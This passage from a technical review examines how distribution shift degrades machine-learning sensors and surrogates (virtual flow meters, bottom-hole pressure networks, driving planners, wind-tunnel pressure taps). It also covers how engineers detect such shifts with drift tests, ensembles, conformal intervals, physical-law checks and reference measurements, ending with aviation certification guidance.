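The first term is the lag behind the drift, and the second is test noise that the model has absorbed. With σ = 3% and a drift of 1% a week, the results are:

| Update | Tests every week | Tests every four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the difference (k = 0.5) | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| The whole difference (k = 1) | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Cautious updates work better than full updates with weekly tests, but worse with monthly tests. With monthly tests, even full updates leave an error of 5%, because the well drifts by 4% before the next test.

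Building physics into the model and using data from other wells helped more than frequent updating. With only separator tests, the physical, hybrid and multi-task models all had much lower errors than the single-well neural network. *Multi-task learning for virtual flow metering* (2021) reports a similar benefit across 55 wells in four groups. Sharing weights between wells lowered the error by 25 to 50% on average in the groups where single-well models did badly.

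### Transfer to another oil field

Fernandes, Gildin and Sampaio (2026), in *Soft Sensor for Bottom-Hole Pressure Estimation in Petroleum Wells*, trained two networks to estimate the pressure at the bottom of a well, where gauges often fail and cost too much to replace. One of the networks, an LSTM, also reads the previous day's values. They pretrained both on a Brazilian offshore field with 45 wells, then fine-tuned them on 15,269 daily samples from another with 15 wells, where pressures are higher and operators more often inject gas to lift the oil. They tested the networks on a platform left out of the fine-tuning and on the last year of data from the whole second field.

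| Network and test data | Without transfer learning | New layer added, rest frozen | All layers fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network, other platform | 7.09% | 2.77% | 2.73% |
| Simple network, last year | 5.72% | 1.58% | 1.14% |
| LSTM, other platform | 3.41% | 2.74% | 1.56% |
| LSTM, last year | 1.00% | 1.18% | 0.81% |

Fine-tuning all the layers worked best throughout. Adding a layer to the LSTM slightly raised its error on the last year, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The paper first describes the networks without transfer learning as trained only on the second field, but later as trained on the first field and used on the second unchanged. Its explanation of their errors fits the later description. If the later description is right, the results include no network trained only on the second field, so they don't show whether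 the first field's data were needed.

*Steady-state 1D two-phase flow differentiable modeling* (2026), a study by Petrobras and the University of Campinas, compared two ways of training a model of pressure and temperature along a well. Pretraining on laboratory experiments and then fine-tuning on sparse field data made the model significantly more accurate than training on the field data alone.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest retraining every four to six months, but they did not compare intervals. Retraining also requires recent gauge readings, and the estimate is most useful for wells whose gauge has failed. For those wells, the new data have to come from neighbouring wells. The LSTM's error on the left-out platform, about twice its error on the last year, is therefore the better guide to its accuracy there.

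### A model that follows a drifting meter

A backup that keeps training on readings from the instrument it is meant to check can learn that instrument's errors, as with the angle sensors in a wind tunnel. In a well, this can happen too slowly for anyone to notice.

Suppose a well produces a steady 100 m³ an hour with a pressure drop of 25 bar. The virtual meter uses Q = c√(p₁ − p₂) with c = 20, which gives the right answer. The multiphase meter then starts to drift, and its reading rises by 1 m³ an hour each month. Every month, the engineers adjust c until the virtual meter matches the multiphase meter.

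| Month | True flow | Multiphase meter | Updated model | Model never updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 106 | 106 | 100 |
| 12 | 100 | 112 | 112 | 100 |

The two agree perfectly after every update, and just before an update they never differ by more than 1 m³ an hour, which looks like ordinary noise. By the end of the year, c has risen to 22.4 and both are wrong by 12%.

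If the engineers kept a copy of the model and never updated it, its estimates would increasingly differ from the updated model's, but the difference would not show the cause. If sand had worn the valve instead, the true flow would have risen to 112 with exactly the same pressures and meter readings, and the updated model, not the old copy, would be correct. One separator test would show which flow is correct, because its error of 1 or 2% is much smaller than the difference between 100 and 112.

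Grimstad and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their results. They tested the networks trained on multiphase meter data against the same meters, so a systematic meter error would not appear in the score. Those networks had lower errors than the ones trained on separator tests, and the team suggests that the quantity of data may matter more than its quality. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two groups were tested against different references.

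In a field study, *Virtual flow-tool for monitoring and troubleshooting multiphase flow meters*, Vidyadharan, Black and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by scoring their models against a separator. They used boosted decision trees to build virtual meters for three flowlines that run into one separator. Only about a day of training data in total came from separator tests of a single line, and about 50 days came from periods when engineers trusted the multiphase meters.

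Over eight months, the models trained on separator tests had average errors of 16.6% for oil, 18.6% for gas and 13.2% for water. Training on the larger set of multiphase meter readings reduced these errors to 8.4%, 12.2% and 5.9%, so more data helped even though the meters were less accurate than the separator tests. But the meters tended to read too high for gas, and the models trained on them gave gas estimates close to the meters' values. The separator tests measured flow accurately, but with only one line flowing, the back pressure probably differed from normal production, making the models' inputs unrepresentative.

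In March 2025, operators sent flow from other wells into the flowlines, which changed the balance of oil and water. Without retraining after the change, the meter-trained models had an oil error of 18.4%, or 8.4% if their inputs included two electrical measurements that respond to water. Adding these measurements also raised the water error from 3.4% to 5.9%.

### Faulty tests and forgotten conditions

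When tests are scarce, a single bad one can do as much harm as a drifting meter. Nesland, Grimstad and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Informed Training Data Filtering for Enhanced Virtual Flow Meter Performance*, measured the effect of bad records on ten simulated wells in which roughly 30 to 60% of the training records were faulty. A simple physical model had an error of 12.5% when fitted to all the records and 4.1% after perfect filtering. The error was 5.4% when a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) removed suspect records using the sensor values and the operators' comments, and 7.1% when it used the sensor values alone.

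Filtering is harder when a well's conditions drift. Most of the simulated faults were physical changes, such as mineral deposits or wax in the pipe, and the test data contained none of them. In a real well, a deposit can stay for months. Tests made during that time reflect the well's current state, so a filter that rejects them keeps the model fitted to old conditions. The study could not test filtering under drift because the simulated wells had constant reservoir pressure and fluid composition. Nesland and colleagues name changes over time as an open problem.

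Updating on new measurements alone can also make the model less accurate under older conditions. Suppose a well runs for a year with its choke fully open, and the operators then close the choke halfway during maintenance. By then, an online model has gone through hundreds of updates without an example of a half-closed choke. Hotvedt and colleagues warn of this forgetting, but their scores would mostly not reflect it, because they test each online model on the next measurement, when conditions have usually hardly changed.

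Batch updating keeps the old examples, including any that wear has made wrong. A physical model has an advantage because its formula links valve position to flow even at positions that recent data do not cover. Engineers could also replay a few old measurements at rare valve positions if a new separator test at one of those positions still agrees with them.

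## Checking a fine-tuned model before release and monitoring it in use

New data can repair only some of a network's errors. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe TRIAGE, a procedure for identifying those errors before a team pays for the data. They tested it on driving networks, which take camera images and return a plan, the path the vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. A team that puts a public network into its own van has sensors it can't easily change and few local measurements, much like a team that moves a pressure network to its own wind tunnel.

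### Missing information, late output and unfamiliar data

Huang and colleagues sort a network's errors on a new vehicle by the repair they need.

A sensing gap arises when the sensors don't capture something that the right answer depends on, and fine-tuning can't close it. The best rule for incomplete data can never beat the best rule for complete data, because anyone with the complete data could discard the extra part and use the same rule. The team needs another sensor or a network that requires less information.

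A latency gap arises when the output comes too late. In one simulated town, a network called SimLingo finished every route without a collision when it had unlimited time. With a limit of 500 ms, after which the vehicle repeated its last command, it collided on 80% of the routes. Fine-tuning doesn't help either, since it changed one network's calculation time by only 0.2% and made another 13% slower.

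A distribution gap comes from unfamiliar scenery, road layouts or driving habits, while the sensors and timing stay the same. It is the only one of the three that new data can fix.

This division does not match the one between covariate and concept shift. If the slope of a pressure tap's response changes once and then stays constant, the network can relearn it from new measurements alone. If the tap's offset varies with an unmeasured temperature, the same reading can still have several correct outputs, and the network needs a temperature measurement rather than more pressure readings.

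Missing information and unfamiliar data can be hard to tell apart, because a network can sometimes infer what a sensor no longer shows. Huang and colleagues cropped camera images to 60% of their width and height and fine-tuned two networks on them. On turns, TCP became almost as accurate as after fine-tuning on full images, while ReCogDrive kept an extra error equal to 43% of the improvement from fine-tuning on full images. ReCogDrive's image-reading layers had been frozen. When they were fine-tuned too, the extra error fell to about 20% of that improvement and was no longer clearly different from zero. The effect of frozen layers can therefore look like that of a missing sensor, as it may have in Yılmaz and Bekemeyer's pressure networks. When Huang and colleagues cropped the images to 30%, a large extra error remained whether or not ReCogDrive's image-reading layers were frozen.

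Teams can easily underestimate latency if they time only the network. In the researchers' van, the network LTF calculated a plan in 0.05 seconds, but the plan was typically ready 0.72 seconds after the camera took the newest image. A tokamak alarm has to come about 30 ms before a disruption, so even a small part of such a delay would make the alarm useless.

### A lower error and a more fragile network

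To study the distribution gap, Huang and colleagues took a version of the network TransFuser that had trained only in a driving simulator and fine-tuned it on real images to imitate human drivers. Besides the tracking error, which is the distance from the human driver's path, they measured how sensitive the plans were to poor images:

sensitivity = average of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the plan from the original image, and f(x′) is the plan after they darkened or strongly compressed it.

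After fine-tuning on 1,000 frames, darkening moved the plans 2.4 times as far as before fine-tuning, and compression moved them 3.4 times as far. The tracking error fell with each increase in data, from 8.0 metres before fine-tuning to 1.4 metres after 20,000 frames, but sensitivity to both changes was still above its original level after 20,000 frames. A common remedy, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network, raised both sensitivities by a further factor of 1.6 to 2.0 after 1,000 frames.

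Low sensitivity isn't always good, because a network that doesn't use its input is also insensitive to changes in it. To check for this, the team replaced each image with plain grey and measured how far the plan moved. ReCogDrive's sensitivity to darkening and compression fell by about half after 1,000 frames, but part of the drop came from the model relying less on the image, and its error on turns rose by 15%.

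The same test works for pressure sensors. In the earlier two-tap example, adding a little noise to the readings in a release test would reveal the formula that relies on the difference between them.

### A road test that reversed the offline result

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned LTF, a camera-only relative of TransFuser, on 2,667 samples from their own van. In offline tests on a trip kept out of training, its average error fell from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88. The team would have flagged the network if its sensitivity had risen above 1.5 times the original level or its response to a blank image had fallen below half the original. It passed both offline checks, with sensitivity at 0.66 times the original level and the response to a blank image at 0.99 times.

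The team then tested the fine-tuned LTF on a 143-metre route. The original LTF had reached the end in all five of its trips. The fine-tuned version drifted to the right in both of its trips, and the safety driver took over after 70.8 and 73.2 metres, so the team withheld it. Two trips are very few, but if fine-tuning had made no difference, the chance that both failures in the seven trips would involve the fine-tuned version would be only 1 in 21.

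Huang and colleagues don't identify the cause of the drift, but a simple calculation shows how offline testing could fail to reveal it. Suppose a network always steers 1 degree too far to the right. Offline, each prediction starts from the human driver's position, so 8 metres ahead the plan is off by only 14 cm, which would hardly affect an average error of 0.86 metres. On the road, each new plan starts from wherever the last one took the vehicle. If nothing corrects the heading, the vehicle is 1.2 metres off course after 70 metres.

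In this closed-loop test, the network's outputs affect its later inputs. Rollouts of flow surrogates work similarly, as does an angle-of-attack estimate once a flight-control system acts on it. A sensor that only displays a number has no such loop, so engineers have to test it against known values.

### Comparing new readings with old ones

After release, true values are usually scarce, but new inputs arrive all the time. A two-sample test compares them with a reference set, such as the training data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists several such tests. The F-test, for example, compares variances, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a general-purpose choice for samples of moderate size. The KS test uses the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distributions:

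D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares new readings with a reference set using F(x), the share of readings at or below x. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two sets' F(x) at any x. With a large reference set and m independent new readings, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36/√m, which is 0.19 for 50 new readings and 0.096 for 200.

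Credit-scoring teams often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. It sorts readings into bins and adds up the differences:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i/e_i)

Here a_i is the share of new readings in bin i and e_i is the share in the reference set. Chance alone gives an average PSI of about (number of bins − 1)/m, where m is the number of new readings. With ten bins and 50 new readings, that average is 0.18. Many teams still raise an alarm whenever PSI exceeds 0.2, whatever the sample size.

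Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often drift detectors raise false alarms. Singh ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on US census records with 14 features. Each day's batch was drawn from the reference data, so any alarm was false. Two detectors, MMD and LSDD, compare all the features at once. Another trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records.

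| Days with a false alarm, out of 30 | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Singh then shifted one feature, age, by up to 20 years. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, and the classifier did so on up to 46%. MMD had a low false-alarm rate, but with its default settings it also missed almost all of the drift.

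The low KS figures probably depend on a correction for testing many features. If 14 independent features each have a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, at least one will raise an alarm on about 51% of days. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of features. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but in his detailed results for 50 to 200 records a day, the counts with and without it are identical. The software may have applied it in both cases. An engineer who tests 75 pressure taps without correction can expect far more false alarms than the table shows.

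Unlike census records, sensor readings also usually depend on each other. Two hundred pressure readings from one second of steady flow may contain little more information than a single reading, so the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) limit would be much too strict.

Larger samples make smaller shifts detectable but take longer to collect. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that detection generally improved with the number of images per test when a network moved from one image collection to another. Its delay figures exclude image collection time because this depends on the application. For sensors, collection can be most of the delay. Smith and colleagues' cone produces about ten smoothed estimates a second, so collecting 200 takes 19 seconds, but collecting 200 samples from a well sampled once a day takes more than six months.

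False alarms also accumulate when a test is repeated. A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm every 20 days on average, and limiting this to one a year requires a level of about 0.27%. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a monitor for continuous use that places imaginary bets that the data have changed in a particular way. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so large winnings are evidence of a shift. The monitor can update its estimate of the kind of change as data arrive while still controlling the average time between false alarms, at least when its calibration set is large. On three real datasets, monitors of this kind detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. The datasets contained material such as clinical notes, so the speed advantage may not hold for pressure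 or vibration signals.

Ai and colleagues' fusion monitor kept false alarms low by adjusting its threshold after every discharge, once the outcome was known. Most sensors in use don't provide this feedback.

### Errors without alarms and alarms without errors

The invented pressure tap example shows that an input test can be a poor guide to accuracy. The network learned c = 0.10 × angle from simulation, but in the tunnel c = 0.09 × angle + 0.05. If the wing spends equal time at all angles from 0 to 12 degrees, the simulated readings spread evenly from 0 to 1.20 and the real ones from 0.05 to 1.13. The two cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.058.

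With 200 independent readings, the KS limit is 0.096, so the test will usually not flag a difference even though the error reaches 0.7 degrees. With about 540 readings or more, it would. But if the wing moved evenly between −0.6 and 12.8 degrees, the real readings would spread from 0 to 1.20, exactly like the simulated ones, and the test could not detect the changed slope with any number of readings.

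Suppose instead that the simulation is perfect and the wing spends a day between 0 and 6 degrees. The readings then range from 0 to 0.60 and D is about 0.5, so ten readings are enough to trigger an alarm even though the network makes no errors.

| Situation | D | Input test with 200 readings | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed slope and offset, 0 to 12 degrees | 0.058 | Usually silent | 0.7° |
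| Changed slope and offset, −0.6 to 12.8 degrees | 0 | Silent, apart from chance alarms | 0.8° |
| Perfect simulation, 0 to 6 degrees | 0.5 | Alarm | 0° |

An alarm from an input test is therefore a reason to make a reference measurement, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. Reference measurements are still needed when the test raises no alarm.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, and an engineer can raise an alarm when their answers differ too much. For K networks with outputs f_k and an average output f̄, the average squared error splits into two parts:

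(1/K) Σ (f_k − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/K) Σ (f_k − f̄)²

Engineers can calculate the last term, the spread, without knowing the true value y. They usually need to know the error of the average, (f̄ − y)², but they can't infer it from the spread when all the networks make the same mistake.

Fine-tuning on too little data can produce such a shared mistake. After the tunnel team fine-tuned the invented sensor only at 2 degrees, the network with an adjusted offset returned 11.0 degrees at a true angle of 12 degrees, and the network with an adjusted slope and offset returned 10.94 degrees. Their spread is 0.03 degrees, but their average is 1.03 degrees too low.

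Networks trained with different simulators are more likely to disagree where the physics is uncertain. Suppose a second turbulence model gives c = 0.09 × angle + 0.02. At a reading of 1.13, a network trained with it returns 12.3 degrees, while the original network returns 11.3. The one-degree difference is a useful warning, but comparing the networks would still miss any effect that both simulators leave out, such as wing bending.

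### Conformal intervals and exchangeability

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval for a new output. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Keep n measurements with known true values out of training.
2. Calculate the absolute error |y − f(x)| for each and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For 90% intervals, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
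4. For each new input, report the range from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With n = 9, the position is 9, so q is the largest of the nine errors. With fewer than nine measurements, the position is past the end of the list, so no finite 90% interval has the guarantee.

The interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time if the old and new measurements are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the errors. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, because larger errors make the interval wider.

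A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the tunnel team calibrates the offset-corrected sensor on nine measurements at 2 degrees, the errors might all be below 0.05 degrees. The sensor would then report 11.0 ± 0.05 degrees when the true angle is 12 degrees. Weighting the calibration errors can correct for a known covariate shift, but not for a changed slope.

For a prediction about a new tunnel run, the exchangeable units are whole runs, and a 95% interval needs at least 19 of them for calibration. Smith and colleagues' cone study has only 16 runs, so it couldn't support such an interval even if the team used them all.

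Even a valid coverage guarantee for prediction intervals holds only on average. If an aircraft spends 95% of its time at low angles of attack, 90% intervals could miss every true value near stall and still reach 90% coverage overall, so high angles need separate calibration.

When true values keep arriving, the intervals can adapt. One method changes the target miss rate α_t after each result:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (0.10 − miss_t)

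The term miss_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises the rate by 0.005. An engineer can treat rapidly widening intervals as an alarm. But the method needs true values throughout, and a backup sensor often lacks them.

### Checks against physical laws

Some outputs have to satisfy a known law whatever their true values are. If several wells flow into one separator, their estimated flows should add up to the measured total:

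r = ΣQ_i − Q_total

Suppose five virtual meters each estimate 100 m³ an hour with a typical random error of 5, and the separator's error is also 5. The typical size of r is then √(6 × 5²), or about 12, and an alarm set at three times this size goes off at about 37. If all five meters drifted upwards by 12, r would be about 60 and the alarm would go off. If only one meter drifted by 12, the alarm would usually not go off. If two meters drifted by 30 in opposite directions, r would not change.

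Engineers can run similar checks on a surrogate. They can add up its predicted surface pressures and compare the resulting lift with a force balance reading. They can also test whether a predicted velocity field conserves mass, though this is harder with planar PIV, which does not measure velocity perpendicular to the light sheet.

These checks catch impossible outputs but can miss wrong outputs that are physically possible. A network that perfectly reproduces a RANS simulation satisfies that simulation's equations, including its faulty turbulence model. Comparing the network with a force balance is more informative, because the balance measures forces in the real flow. A single pressure tap provides no check, because any reading within its range corresponds to some possible angle.

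### Reference measurements on a schedule

Comparing the network's output with a known reference value can reveal concept shifts that input tests miss. The reference must not share the faults of the instrument that supplied the training data. For example, if the training data came from a flow meter that drifts, the same meter can't provide the reference. The checks must also cover the whole operating range.

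Averaging repeated comparisons makes a check more sensitive. Suppose each comparison at 12 degrees has a random error of typical size 0.3 degrees, and the team raises an alarm when the average difference exceeds three times its typical error. When there is no fault, 0.27% of checks will raise a false alarm.

| Comparisons per check | Alarm limit | Chance of detecting an error of 0.7° | Average delay with weekly checks |
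| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90° | 25% | 3.5 weeks |
| 4 | 0.45° | 95% | 0.55 weeks |

If the fault starts at a random time between two checks, the average delay before it is detected is T × (1/p − 1/2), where T is the time between checks and p is the chance that a check detects the fault. Making four comparisons once a week therefore finds this fault much sooner than making one comparison every other day, which takes about seven days on average.

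*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats monitoring as a continuous hypothesis test. The test compares the model's average error since release with its error under normal conditions, and raises an alarm only when the increase is large enough to count as harmful. This avoids alarms about shifts that don't affect accuracy. But an average since release reacts slowly to a late fault. After 100 checks with an error of 0.1 degrees and ten with an error of 1.0, the average is still only 0.18 degrees. A sensor that has worked for years would need an average over a shorter window.

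Prediction-powered methods in general make scarce true values go further by adding a cheaper estimate g, such as the reading of a vane:

estimated error = average of |f − g| over all readings + average of (|f − y| − |f − g|) over the reference checks

The average over all readings has little random error because there are so many of them, and the average over the reference checks corrects for the vane's errors. The saving is large only if the vane is fairly accurate.

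### Deliberate shifts in small wind and light tunnels

Engineers can produce distribution shifts on purpose instead of waiting for them to occur. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices that do this. One is a small wind tunnel with two fans, several barometers and a hatch that lets air out. The other is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, light sensors and a camera. A program can change both the physical conditions and the sensor settings, such as the camera's exposure time or the number of samples a barometer averages for each reading.

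One test used a small network trained to infer the position of the hatch from the pressure curve after a short burst of the intake fan. Its accuracy fell when the load on the exhaust fan, the location of the barometer, or a barometer setting was changed. Merely making the barometer average more samples could make the network fail, even though the air behaved as before and the readings were, if anything, less noisy. A routine change to a sensor's settings can therefore require a new release test.

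In another test, models predicted the reading of a light sensor. A linear model that used only the colour settings of the light source, which directly cause the reading, was the most stable across all the shifts. Models with additional inputs had lower errors on the original data but did worse when a shift affected those inputs. Choosing a model by its error on the original data would have favoured the less stable models.

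Experimenters can also use the chambers to test the monitors, because they know exactly when each change happened. Gamella and colleagues tried a change detector called changeforest on wind-tunnel signals. It found the abrupt changes but missed subtle ones, such as a slight change in the variance of a fan's electric current.

*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) used the same devices to test pretrained forecasting networks. These networks accept a planned setting, such as a future fan load, and predict what a sensor will read. An operator can run the forecast with two settings and take the difference between the predictions as the effect of the change. In the wind tunnel, raising the intake fan's load by one unit raises a pressure reading by 16.4 units. The pretrained forecasters predicted 0.2 to 0.5 times this effect, or roughly 3 to 8 units. In the light tunnel, they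 predicted 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect of a lamp's current on a colour sensor.

A model can score well on ordinary accuracy and still get the direction of an effect wrong. On a separate simulated benchmark, two of the forecasters predicted values more accurately than any other method that wasn't given the true model. Yet they got the direction of an effect right in only 67 to 68% of cases, compared with 77% for a simple regression.

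Bai then trained one forecaster, Chronos-2, further on 3,000 synthetic series in which the control varied independently of other causes. Its predicted response rose to between 0.65 and 0.73 times the true effect in the wind tunnel, but overshot in the light tunnel, at 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect. The training also caused clear forgetting, raising the average error on a standard set of hourly forecasts by 47%. Mixing in synthetic series like those from the original pretraining cut the increase to 10%, and adding low-rank adaptation cut it to between 1 and 3%. However, the model trained with both changes predicted only about half the true effect in the wind tunnel and still overshot in the light tunnel, so a test on one device would not have predicted its behaviour on the other.

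The same kind of test works for the pressure tap, and it doesn't require knowing the wing's exact angle. If the team turns the wing by 10 degrees, the estimate should change by 10 degrees, but the simulation-trained network's estimate changes by only 9. The test can detect this slope error even if the angle scale has an unknown offset, but it can't detect an error in the network's offset.

### What aviation guidance asks

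The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. Its main guidance document, Issue 02 of a concept paper from March 2024, sets out initial objectives for AI that assists or works with people, but EASA says this guidance is not yet definitive or detailed. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) then opened Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation, for comments until August 2026.

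In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) summarises the evidence it expects. A developer should show that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The agency suggests that authorities ask about:

- the boundaries of that domain, and what the system should not do;
- whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions;
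- whether the training data are representative;
- how the operator will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

These questions don't set numerical limits. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own qualification if someone independently verifies all its outputs. By that logic, a network would need less evidence if engineers always check its pressure estimates against measurements than if they use the estimates unchecked in safety-related work.

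According to Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance requires a system in operation to monitor the environmental conditions and check that they match the training distribution. The permitted conditions form the operational design domain, which might specify a range of altitudes, the lighting and the weather. Defining that domain for a neural network is still difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network and its data.

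Checking that conditions match the training data mainly guards against covariate shift, so the hypothetical pressure tap would pass such a check in the tunnel. Answering EASA's separate question about declining performance requires reference measurements.

A well-chosen operating range can still catch some concept shifts, because it can include quantities that the network doesn't receive. Kulkarni and colleagues' corrected aircraft surrogate doesn't receive air density as an input, although denser air bends the wing more. If the operating range limits air density and a separate instrument measures it, the operator can tell that the surrogate is outside its tested conditions even when all its inputs look normal.
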